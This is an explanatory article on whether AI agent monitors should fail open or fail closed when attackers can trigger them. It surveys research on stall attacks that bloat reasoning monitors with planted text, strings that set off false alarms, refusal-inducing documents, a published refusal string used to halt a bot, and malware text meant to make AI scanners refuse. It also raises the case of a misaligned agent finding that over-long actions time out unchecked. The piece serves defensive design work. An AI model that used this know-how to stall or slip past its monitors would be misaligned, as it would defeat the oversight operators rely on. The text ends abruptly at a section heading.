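# Should AI agent monitors fail open or fail closed when adversaries can trigger them?

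## What do "fail open" and "fail closed" mean for an agent monitor?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. These actions can do damage, so many operators add a monitor, a separate check that reads each proposed action and its context and returns a verdict of allow or block before the action runs. The monitor may fail to return a usable verdict, for example because it crashes, runs out of time, or produces an answer that the surrounding software cannot parse. When that happens, a system that fails open lets the action run, and a system that fails closed blocks it.

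Designers of other automatic safeguards face the same choice, and they often make it with accidents in mind, such as a power cut or a broken wire. But agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. A stranger who can make the monitor fail can get an action through unchecked if it fails open, or stop the agent if it fails closed.

### The agent loop and the monitor's place in it

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model selected) and feeds the result back in the next prompt.

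A company might use such an agent to restock toner and pay its suppliers. The agent reads a supplier's web page and proposes an order for twelve cartridges. Ordinary software places the order, and the confirmation page goes into the next prompt. Later the agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay €4,180 into the bank account printed on it. A monitor checks each proposed action before the software carries it out.

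A payment of €4,180 looks the same whether or not the company owes the money, so the monitor needs context. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on monitors, represents the monitor's input at step *t* as a pair, *c*ₜ = (*τ*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is the proposed action and *τ*ₜ is the trajectory so far: the user's task, everything the agent has observed, its memory and its earlier actions. The supplier's web page is one of those observations, so text that an outsider wrote can reach the monitor as well as the agent.

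Zhou and colleagues sort monitors into three types. A rule-based monitor extracts fixed features, such as the tool's name or the payee, and applies hand-written conditions, such as blocking payments to accounts missing from the approved list. It is fast and predictable, but it cannot assess whether a permitted payment makes sense. A classifier is a trained model that gives the action a harm score and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. It works well on the kinds of attack it was built for and poorly on new ones. A reasoning monitor is a large language model that writes an analysis and ends with a verdict. It can compare the invoice with the order and the order with the task, and detect that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. It is also the slowest of the three, and the time it takes depends on its input.

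Some monitors can do more than allow or block a call. The one in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required field is missing, and the agent revises the call and tries again. If the retries run out, the monitor blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

### Checks before the action and reviews after it

A monitor can block an action only if the action waits for the monitor's result. Much monitoring happens afterward. For example, a program checks yesterday's payments and flags the odd ones, and someone phones the bank. If that program crashes overnight, the company has a backlog and must decide whether the agent may keep working in the meantime, but it can't block yesterday's payments because the money has gone. The choice between failing open and failing closed arises in full only where the monitor must check each action before it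 happens. Any delay in such a monitor also delays the agent.

Whether the action waits depends on the software around the monitor. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined the controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run in agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. These controls assume what the paper calls a barrier, meaning that no action behind the gate takes effect while the run is paused. The assumption failed in five frameworks with four different execution designs, so a single programmer's mistake is an unlikely explanation.

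*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular open-source agents. In one of them, a browser agent called Skyvern, the policy engine denied a click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the denial. A monitor like this runs before the action but can only review it, so setting it to fail closed would change nothing.

### Suspicion, a missing verdict and missing evidence

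People use "fail open" and "fail closed" loosely, for at least three different situations.

Often the monitor works and finds something suspicious. For example, the bank account on an invoice differs from last month's, and the monitor gives the payment a harm score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has to choose the threshold at which a score blocks a payment. A low threshold stops more fraud but also more honest invoices. Because the monitor is still working, setting a low threshold is different from failing closed, although it can feel similar.

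Strictly, "fail open" and "fail closed" describe what a system does when its monitor returns no verdict. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that control robots, describes a monitoring layer that crashes or stops responding. The system can then either allow unmonitored execution (fail open) or halt all actions (fail closed). The paper's own design halts, but the paper warns that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical work.

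Failing closed has to cover more than crashes. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), another robot system, rejects an action if fields are missing, information about the robot's state is out of date, the mission has expired or the checker has an internal error. If the authorization program stops running, the controller still may not run the model's raw action.

Software can easily fail open without anyone having argued for it. Weng and colleagues describe an optional policy check in Google's Gemini CLI that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the check's six return paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards would block the call if a checker reported an error, but they never fire because the policy check has already turned each error into an ordinary "allow". The study found fail-open handling in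 30 of the 40 systems, though that count covers every kind of model call, not only safety checks.

Missing evidence is the hardest of these situations to notice. The monitor returns a prompt, well-formed answer, but either it never received the relevant content or its finding never reached the step that blocks. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 such faults across 11 groups of projects by running each program before and after a public repair. In one, a detector flagged a forbidden pattern, but the framework dropped the result before the blocking decision. In others, the content had moved to a part of the request that the monitor did not read. Liao picked cases that reproduce cleanly, so the count can't be used to estimate how common these faults are.

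Neither default helps when the monitor returns a verdict despite missing evidence, because the system has no indication that the verdict is unreliable. If a supplier sends the invoice as an image and the monitor reads only text, it may well return "allow". A monitor that detects the missing evidence can withhold its verdict, so that the default applies. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes one that fails closed whenever it cannot determine what a call would do, for example a general shell command or a market order without a price.

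Designers sometimes withhold evidence from a monitor on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own prose. Hostile text on a web page therefore cannot reach the monitor directly. But when the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor cannot tell whether the name came from a database or the agent made it up. The purchasing company faces the same tradeoff. A monitor that never reads supplier pages is harder for suppliers to manipulate, but it is also worse at spotting a wrong invoice.

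### "Open" and "closed" in other trades

These terms can confuse readers who know them from engineering, where "open" has more than one meaning. A valve that fails open lets fluid through, which matches the usage for monitors, but an open electrical circuit carries no current. Whether a valve failing open is dangerous depends on whether the pipe carries fuel or cooling water.

Door locks are described as fail-safe or fail-secure. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* explains that a fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power and a fail-secure lock stays locked. The terms describe the outside of the door, and most products of either type still let people leave. Alarm.com's guide *What is the difference between fail-safe and fail-secure* says that a magnetic lock needs a normally closed circuit or constant power to remain locked. Opening the circuit therefore unlocks the door, which the trade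 calls failing safe.

Software security, by contrast, tends to favor failing closed. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw as a design that makes a product respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. The definition leaves out the drawbacks of the more secure state, which may be large for an agent that has work to do.

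### Two kinds of error and two kinds of attack

A false positive is a harmless action that the monitor blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it allows. Anthropic reports the rates of both for its monitor, which runs a quick filter told to lean towards blocking, then a slower reasoning pass over whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the reasoning pass cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false negative rate to 17%, though the 17% comes from only 52 recorded cases.

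Such averages are a weak guide when an attacker chooses the inputs. A false-alarm attack exploits the monitor's threshold by planting content that makes it block harmless actions. A stall attack plants content that keeps the monitor from reaching a verdict in time, so the default determines whether the action runs. Zhou and colleagues did this with text alone. An attacker who knows which fields the monitor skips can put the harmful part there and doesn't need the monitor to fail.

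Research on spam filters and network intrusion detectors produced a vocabulary for this twenty years ago. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) distinguished attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. In an integrity attack, the detector classifies an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable, and its purpose may be to make the administrator switch the detector off. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote that integrity attacks work through false negatives and availability attacks usually work through false positives. They also gave the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants the filter to block traffic to a competitor's shop, a motive that also fits the case of the purchasing agent.

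The same taxonomy separates attacks that corrupt a detector's training from attacks on the finished detector. A supplier who plants text on a web page is attacking the finished detector, and for years few people worried about attacks of this kind that target availability. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) described them as possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest". By 2025 Vassilev and colleagues were listing availability attacks among the known uses of indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. Their examples include telling the model to do a time-consuming task first or to stop using a particular tool.

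A stall attack targets the monitor's availability, and the operator's default determines what the attacker achieves. If the system fails closed, the agent stops and the company loses availability too. If the system fails open, the payment goes out unchecked, and the attack on availability becomes a breach of integrity. Zhou and colleagues therefore set two goals for a monitor: safety, meaning that it blocks harmful actions and allows harmless ones, and bounded availability, meaning that it answers within predictable limits on time and computation.

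### The possible adversaries

Agents also do harm with no adversary present, through overeagerness or honest mistakes. Anthropic lists these among four causes of dangerous actions, along with planted instructions and misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own.

A misaligned model would make the agent itself the adversary. Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for misalignment before release. It still withholds the agent's prose from its monitor so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. Unlike an outsider, the agent writes the action that the monitor reads, and where the system returns denials to it, it can reword the action and try again. If the monitor tended to time out on unusually long or convoluted actions and the system let them through, the agent might discover this.

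An insider, such as an accounts clerk or a contractor who maintains the system, may know the threshold, the time limit and the list of approved payees. Some insiders can change those settings or switch the monitor off, which engineers call bypassing it.

The outsider has the least access. In the attacks that Zhou and colleagues studied, this person can only put text where an agent may come across it. The outsider cannot alter the monitor, read its instructions, choose the user's task, or make the agent visit a given page, and can observe only how long a request takes, whether it times out, and whether the action eventually happens. These limits restrict a supplier less, because the purchasing agent reads the supplier's pages every week and the supplier can see whether the order and the payment arrive.

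## Can an outsider make a monitor block or stall at will?

Laboratory tests show that an outsider can severely delay some monitors using only text that the agent reads. Causing false alarms on demand looks harder, because the most successful attacks require editing the user's files or the model's training data, and a supplier with a web page can do neither. Planted documents can also make a model refuse to answer, though the results vary widely with the model and the question.

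### False alarms with no attacker

Some monitors rarely block harmless material. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. However, the test used harmless prompts, and an agent's monitor may read many other kinds of material.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on harmless tool outputs, the text that programs return when an agent calls them. False positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks even with no adversary. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. The same detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of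 emails, so a buyer who tried it on ordinary text would not have seen the problem.

Certain words can make a model more likely to refuse a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These were assistants declining to help, not monitors blocking actions, but if a monitor reacts to words in the same way, harmless text can trigger it.

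### Short strings that set off a classifier

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that make a safety model reject any request that contains them. Their best-known result is for Llama Guard 3, a predecessor of the classifier above. Strings of about 30 characters, built only from English words, made it reject over 97% of harmless requests, from maths problems to programming questions. To a person, these strings look more like gibberish than a threat.

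Zhang and colleagues considered four threat models, which differ in what the attacker can access. Three involve the prompt template, the fixed text that a user's software wraps around each request.

| Threat model | Access the attacker needs | Highest share of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-box prompt injection | Write access to the user's template, plus a copy of the safety model | 98.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
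| Black-box prompt injection | Write access to the template, plus the ability to query the model | 86.6% (Llama Guard 3), 52.7% (GPT-3.5), 15.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Control over some of the model's additional training data | 57.4% (GPT-3.5), 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a hidden trigger | Control over training data and write access to the template | 77.8% (GPT-3.5), 12.5% (GPT-4o) |

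An attacker might get this access through a flaw in the user's software, a phishing message that offers a ready-made template, or a job with the model's developer. An attacker with this access could instead break the user's program, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a string in a template is harder to notice. The purchasing company's suppliers don't have this access.

According to the paper's summary, twenty poisoned training examples made a ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, refuse 78% of requests. The attack also required a trigger sentence in the user's template. The newer GPT-4o refused far less often. Both models are now outdated, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

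Other measurements are more relevant to planted text. An attacker with a copy of Llama Guard 3 succeeded 98.8% of the time when the string came at the end of the request and 83.5% when it was inserted at a random place. An attacker who could only query the model succeeded 51.3% of the time with the string at a random place. The strings also worked better on short requests than on long ones, and the longest request in the study had about 3,000 characters. An agent's monitor may have to read far more than that, including several web pages and the agent's earlier actions, so a string in one of those pages would probably be less effective.

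Attackers have a large advantage if they know which monitor the victim runs. Strings prepared against Llama Guard 3 set off Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.7%. Operators who use an openly available classifier give attackers this advantage, because attackers can download the same one. Successive versions of Llama Guard in the study also became easier to set off, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that developers were not paying attention to deliberately triggered false alarms.

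### Planted documents that make a model refuse

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a model along with the question. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can put text in front of the model, much as a supplier can when an agent reads its pages.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added one document to the millions that a question-answering system searches. With six small open models, the system stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Refusals attract less suspicion than false answers because models often refuse and a refusal contains no claim to fact-check.

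The attacker must be able to edit the planted document repeatedly, query the system, and read its replies. Preparing one document took an average of 160 rounds of about 30 trial queries each, or roughly 5,000 queries. The attacker must also know the exact wording of the victim's question, and the document had no effect on other questions because the system never retrieved it for them. The documents also transferred poorly to other models. Those prepared against one small model stopped at most 19% of questions on another. When Shafran and colleagues prepared documents directly against GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, they stopped 30% and 10% of questions respectively, but they tested only ten questions on each model.

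Only some of the refusals cited safety; in others, the model replied that it lacked information. Even so, models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place even without an attack, because the question set off a filter for sexual content.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, removed the need for trial queries by planting documents that trigger a model's safety training. In the version that assumes least, the attacker knows the victim's questions but nothing about the model or the retrieval system, and plants one document for each question. Across eight models, this blocked answers to between 65% and 97% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, and 25% to 69% in two other question sets. The HotpotQA figures may be partly due to the difficulty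 of the questions. The system failed to answer 43% of them even without an attack, and Suo and colleagues excluded those from the count.

Both groups attacked models that answer questions rather than monitors that judge actions. But many monitors also run on safety-trained models, and a monitor that replies "I can't help with that" has returned no verdict. A document that provokes a refusal could therefore prevent a verdict, as a stall attack does, but without the delay.

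The closest test of planted false alarms on an agent comes from Zhou and colleagues. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asks its own model to rate the risk of each action. In normal use, the model rated no action as high-risk. After the researchers planted text in a project's configuration file or its README, the file that introduces the project, the model rated some legitimate actions as medium or high risk. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and the false alarms were a by-product of an attack meant to cause delay. Still, the attacker needed only to plant text, and the model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was much newer than those in the other studies.

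### Text that delays a monitor

The stall attack requires no trial queries to the victim's monitor. Zhou and colleagues prepared their text on their own machines against one open monitor model, TS-Guard-8B, and then gave the same text to other monitors. Each monitor wrote reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as it wrote for harmless text of the same length. Some models never finished and repeated themselves until they reached a length limit.

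The paper reports that the effect carried over to eight further models, but its main results show transfer to seven, because the eight models listed there include TS-Guard-8B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote between 16 and 28 times as much as usual, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 63 times as much, the highest ratio. This text worked on models from several unrelated developers, unlike the strings that set off Llama Guard 3 but hardly affected GPT-4o.

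Zhou and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with six earlier methods for making language models waste computation. None raised its computation above 1.2 times the normal amount, though two were partial reconstructions because the inventors had not released their code. These methods mostly try to distract a model, for example with a long puzzle. A general assistant may start solving the puzzle, but a monitor has instructions to judge an action, so it inspects the puzzle rather than solving it. Zhou and colleagues' text resembles a safety analysis, so the monitor treats it as part of its job.

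That resemblance also makes the text hard to filter out. When the researchers ran it through ProtectAI's detector for planted instructions, the detector gave it an attack probability below 0.001. This appears to be the same detector that flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

### Why a thorough monitor is easier to delay

The amount of work a reasoning monitor does varies. It writes its analysis piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything it has read and written so far. It is usually instructed to consider several kinds of risk and weigh the evidence for each, so material that appears to raise more risks gives it more to consider. The growing analysis also becomes a pattern for the model to continue.

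Zhou and colleagues found signs of this inside the model. During these loops, the model drew on the headings in its own analysis 9.6 times as heavily as usual, and its uncertainty about each next word fell by half. They conclude that the model had stopped weighing evidence and was mechanically filling in a form. An operator could tell the monitor to skip most of the analysis, but that analysis is the reason to use a reasoning monitor.

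It is less clear whether more capable models are easier to delay. Zhou and colleagues argue that they are, because they follow the planted text's structure more faithfully. Yet in one of their comparisons, the delay grew 27.6 times for GPT-4o mini, a small model that doesn't reason separately before answering, and only 6.9 times for DeepSeek-R1, which does. Ratios can also mislead, because a model that normally writes a lot starts from a high baseline. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the longest analysis in the main tests, over 500,000 characters, but that was only 26 times its usual length.

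Monitors that give short answers held up better. ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of agents that operate a desktop computer, checks each action three times, and planted text reaches all three checks because they read the same material. But its developers had trained it to write a brief analysis and a verdict, about 170 tokens (words or parts of words) per check, and then stop. Planted text alone did not overcome that training. To delay ShieldAgent, Zhou and colleagues had to force the model to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which increased the time to check one action from 12.4 seconds to 178.6. This requires some control over the software that runs the model, which their own description of the outsider rules out, so a supplier would have failed to delay ShieldAgent.

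Giving short answers does not protect a monitor from false alarms, though. Llama Guard 3 also gives short answers, and Zhang and colleagues' strings set it off almost every time. GPT-4o resisted those strings much better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning, but they did not test that explanation, and GPT-4o does not normally reason at length before it answers. Neither group tried both kinds of attack on the same monitors, so it remains unclear whether monitors that are harder to delay are also easier to set off.

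### What the delay does to working agents

Zhou and colleagues also planted their text in the environments of complete agents. On a test shopping site, human visitors would not have seen the text, but the monitor read it at every step. The average time per check rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. In the worst case, the checks during a checkout took almost 22 minutes in total. Most operators would set a time limit much shorter than that.

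The longest single check took 730.8 seconds, about 148 times the normal figure. It happened in a system built with LangGraph, a framework for making several agents work together, where a monitor read the messages that passed between them. On average, checks in that system took about 8 times as long as normal when the planted text was in agents' messages and 10 times as long when it was in tool outputs. The effect also varied by subject, with the monitor writing an average of 12 times as much as usual on healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times as much on legal tasks. An outsider who plants text therefore can't count on causing much of a delay.

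When agents share a monitor, one poisoned document can delay agents that never read it. In one setup, a supervising agent gave work to four others, and a single monitor checked them one at a time. While the monitor checked the poisoned agent, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. At the purchasing company, a supplier's page could delay the agent that answers customers' emails if that agent shares a monitor with the agent that reads the page.

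Text planted in a shared file can also keep causing delays, because the file stays in the project until someone removes it and other developers' agents would read the same text. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a poisoned README would raise the checking time for one coding task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. They seem to have calculated this figure rather than timed a run. Fifteen checks at 9.2 seconds each take 138 seconds, and the planted text increased the model's reasoning 25.9 times on average, which multiplies out to just under an hour.

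The researchers did not test commercial coding agents because they could not see what those agents' monitors write. They group Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenHands, but Claude Code's monitor is separate and does not see tool results. A poisoned README could therefore reach the monitor only indirectly, for instance if the agent copied part of the file into a command.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

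People have used planted text to stop AI systems in practice, although the best-documented method relied on a testing feature. Anthropic used to publish a string that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains that anyone who could get this string into a web page, support ticket or log that Claude read could stop it from responding. If the software resent the whole conversation with each request, every later request failed too. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

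Before then, a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the bot stopped responding and that another editor then formally blocked its account. The agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), says that every scheduled run failed when it fetched the agent's talk page, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so its operator first removed the Wikipedia task, but the failures continued. The editors could fairly claim to be the defenders in this case.

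*Blocking Claude* describes a website owner who put the same string in web pages to keep Claude away. This did not always work, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one. All this shows how easily planted text reaches a model. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can set off an ordinary safety filter at will, because Anthropic designed this string to cause a refusal.

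Malware writers have tried to exploit models' ordinary safety filters. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (June 2026), Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, described a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that began with text about weapons. The text had no effect on the program and was there to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse the file before it reached the malicious code. Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude refused in every setting, and Gemini refused through its API but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the malware and the planted text.

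A scanner that counts a refusal as "nothing found" would fail open and let this file through. Researchers at Socket, another security company, found similar text in malicious Python packages, but they say conventional detection still works, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) includes the same assessment. Neither Cohen nor Schneier on Security names an organisation whose scanner the text defeated.

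None of these cases involved a separate monitor that checks an agent's actions, and there seems to be no public report of anyone stalling one outside a laboratory. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Although the person who planted the string on Wikipedia left a comment announcing a test of the "claude killswitch", the agent's operator needed twelve hours to find it. A stall attack would leave a timeout in the log, which a busy server could also cause.

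## What does each default cost once an attacker knows it?

Only one published experiment seems to compare the two defaults under the same attack. Zhou and colleagues ran it on their test shopping site, where hidden text slowed the monitor at every step. An agent attempted ten tasks, such as searching for a product, filling a cart and checking out, on a clean site and then on the poisoned one. On the poisoned site, the monitor had either no time limit or a limit of 30 seconds. When the limit expired, the software allowed the action in one condition and blocked it in another.

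| Condition | Tasks completed | Average checking time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 34 |

The five timeouts in the condition without a limit presumably came from some other limit in the test software.

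When the software blocked on a timeout, it stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions. That is twice the number of timeouts when it let actions through, probably because a blocked agent tries again and the monitor has to reread the same text. Retries would also explain why the average step took 57.51 seconds under a 30-second limit.

When the software allowed actions if the monitor timed out, the agent completed a checkout in 11 steps, and the monitor gave no verdict on 10 of them. The agent filled in the payment details and submitted the order without any review. The task called for a purchase, but a fraudulent order could have gone through the same way.

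With only 10 tasks, the difference between completing 5 and completing 6 could easily be chance. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would complete 6 or more about 38% of the time, and 3 or fewer about 17% of the time. The counts of timeouts and blocked actions are better evidence because they show directly what each default did.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation for the rise to 6 is that the planted text also makes the monitor block legitimate actions, and a timeout that allows the action removes those false alarms. This could explain why the agent did better with that timeout than with no time limit. It doesn't explain why the agent did better than on the clean site, which had no planted text, unless the monitor was already blocking harmless actions there, and chance is a simpler explanation.

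The time limits cut the monitor's average token use per task from 31,203 to 2,409 with the fail-open limit and 5,644 with the fail-closed one. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, a limit on time or length only changes how the monitor fails.

They also report that in their multi-agent test, a monitor that had exhausted its length limit passed malicious content it would normally block. They give no count, and elsewhere in the paper they call this kind of bypass a plausible consequence of failing open. So there is little experimental evidence of harmful actions getting through this way, although software that allows every unchecked action will allow the harmful ones too.

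### When blocking is worth its cost

Whether 34 blocked actions are better or worse than one unchecked payment depends on what each costs. Let *H* be the harm if a bad action runs, *C* the cost of blocking a good action, and *p* the probability that the action is bad. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action then has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

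*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version of this rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. Elkan noted that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes an equivalent rule that doctors use to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

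The purchasing agent's invoice from earlier comes to €5,000, rounded up. If the company blocks a good payment, a clerk has to spend a few minutes releasing it, which costs perhaps €2. The company should therefore block the payment if the chance that the invoice is fake is above 2/5,002, or about 0.04%. Even if it is 99.9% sure that the invoice is genuine, the remaining 0.1% is above that threshold, so it should block the payment.

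Now suppose the agent wants to read a supplier's web page. If a bad page does €1 of harm and blocking a good one still costs €2, the threshold is 2/3, or about 67%. If a monitor gives both the payment and the page a 60% chance of being bad, the company should block the payment and allow the page. In practice, a monitor's harm score may not be a true probability. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

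The estimate of *H* is fairly reliable for a bank transfer. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking authority (EBA) and central bank (ECB), found that bank customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, so a company that pays a false invoice can't count on getting its money back.

*C* is harder to estimate. In Elkan's illustration, a bank that refuses a legitimate card payment loses $20 for annoying the customer, plus income equal to 2% of the payment. It gains $20 for each fraudster it refuses. With those figures, the threshold for a $5,000 payment would be about 2.3%, nearly 60 times the purchasing company's. Late fees or a missed delivery could similarly raise the company's threshold.

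European payment rules also set stricter fraud limits for larger payments. Banks and card companies must normally ask for extra proof of the customer's identity, but they can skip it for some remote card payments if their fraud rate is low enough. As the EBA explains, the limit is 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% for payments up to €250, and 0.01% for payments up to €500.

### How a known default changes the probability

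If the monitor crashes because of a power cut, the formula favours failing open, even for a €5,000 payment. The EBA and ECB report that about 0.002% of credit transfers in 2024 were fraudulent, by number, which is one-twentieth of the 0.04% threshold. Letting the payment through therefore has an expected cost of 10 cents, while blocking it costs almost €2.

The purchasing agent may face more fraud than the average payer because it reads documents from strangers. In 71% of the fraudulent transfers, the fraudster manipulated the payer into sending the money, as a false invoice would manipulate an agent. But the agent's risk would have to be 20 times the average before blocking became cheaper.

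This calculation assumes that the monitor's failure is unrelated to the payment, which may be true of a power cut but isn't true of a stall attack. The calculation should use the probability that a payment is bad given that the monitor returned no verdict on it, and attackers can change that probability.

Whether an attacker has a reason to stall the monitor depends on the default. A thief who has sent the agent a false invoice gains from stalling only if the monitor fails open, because the agent can then pay the invoice unchecked. A saboteur who wants the agent to stop placing orders, perhaps a rival supplier, gains only if the monitor fails closed.

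| Default | Thief | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Stalls the monitor so that the false invoice goes through. The company loses €5,000 each time. | Gains only a delay from a stall, and may try a false-alarm attack instead. |
| Fail closed | Gains nothing from a stall, and has to get the monitor to approve the invoice. | Stalls the monitor so that honest payments stop. The company loses €2 each time. |

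Suppose the company's monitor accidentally times out on 1,000 payments of €5,000 each. At the ordinary fraud rate, allowing them all would lose an expected €100 and blocking them all would cost about €2,000, so failing open is cheaper.

If one thief discovers that the system fails open and stalls the monitor on one false invoice, the probability that an unchecked payment is bad rises from 0.002% to about 0.1%, more than twice the threshold. Failing open then costs about €5,100. Failing closed would still have cost about €2,000, and a saboteur would have had to stall another 1,550 payments to raise that to €5,100. The thief also has no reason to stop after one success.

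If the company switches to failing closed, thieves no longer have a reason to stall the monitor. The saboteur's stalls involve honest payments, so the share of bad payments among the timeouts falls again, possibly below 0.002%. A manager who reviews the log will find a long list of harmless payments that the system blocked. If the manager puts that low rate into the formula, they would switch back to failing open, and the thieves would return.

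Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found this mistake in how companies tuned software that detects network break-ins. Many companies used decision theory, which treats the probability of an attack as fixed, while game theory accounts for how attackers respond to the company's choice. The game-theoretic settings cost the company less in most circumstances, because decision theory often made the detector too strict or too lax. Their follow-up, *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004), reached the same conclusion for fraud detection. But to use game theory, a company has to estimate what attackers gain and lose, which is harder than estimating how often they attack.

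van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that the simpler method still works if the company chooses its inputs carefully. When one side moves first and the other has a single best response, the first side can work out that response to each of its options and use it in an ordinary cost calculation. For the purchasing company, this means using one value of *p* for failing open, with thieves stalling the monitor, and another for failing closed, with saboteurs stalling it. The formula itself doesn't change.

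The company should assume that attackers know the default, because even an outsider can observe timeouts and outcomes and could learn it from a single harmless trial. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) likewise assumes that the attacker knows an anomaly detector's threshold and chooses the most profitable attack against it. The defender picks the threshold that minimizes the loss from such an attack.

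### How many blocked payments equal one theft?

At €2 per blocked payment and €5,000 per theft, a saboteur has to block 2,500 payments to do as much damage as one successful thief. At a company that makes 50 payments a day, the saboteur would have to block every payment for 50 days. At €2 each, the 34 actions that the software blocked in Zhou and colleagues' test would have cost €68.

The saboteur's attack is easier, however, because the thief needs the agent to propose a bad payment and the monitor to stall on that same payment, while the saboteur only needs the monitor to stall on any payment. One poisoned document might block many payments if the agent keeps it in its context, or if several agents share the monitor.

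The cost of a blocked payment also rises as the blockage continues. A clerk can release the first one in a few minutes, but 500 in a week would create a backlog, leading to late fees and suppliers refusing to deliver. If the average cost rose to €100, 50 blocked payments would cost as much as one theft, and the threshold would rise to about 2%. The 2,500 figure therefore applies to a short attack on a company with staff available to release payments.

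Failing closed also protects only partly against the thief. Stalling the monitor no longer gets the payment through, but the monitor may still approve the false invoice. Anthropic's monitor, for example, missed 17% of the harmful actions in a small sample. If this monitor missed false invoices at a similar rate, and stalling it would otherwise have worked every time, failing closed would reduce the expected loss per false invoice from €5,000 to €850.

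### Choosing the default at random

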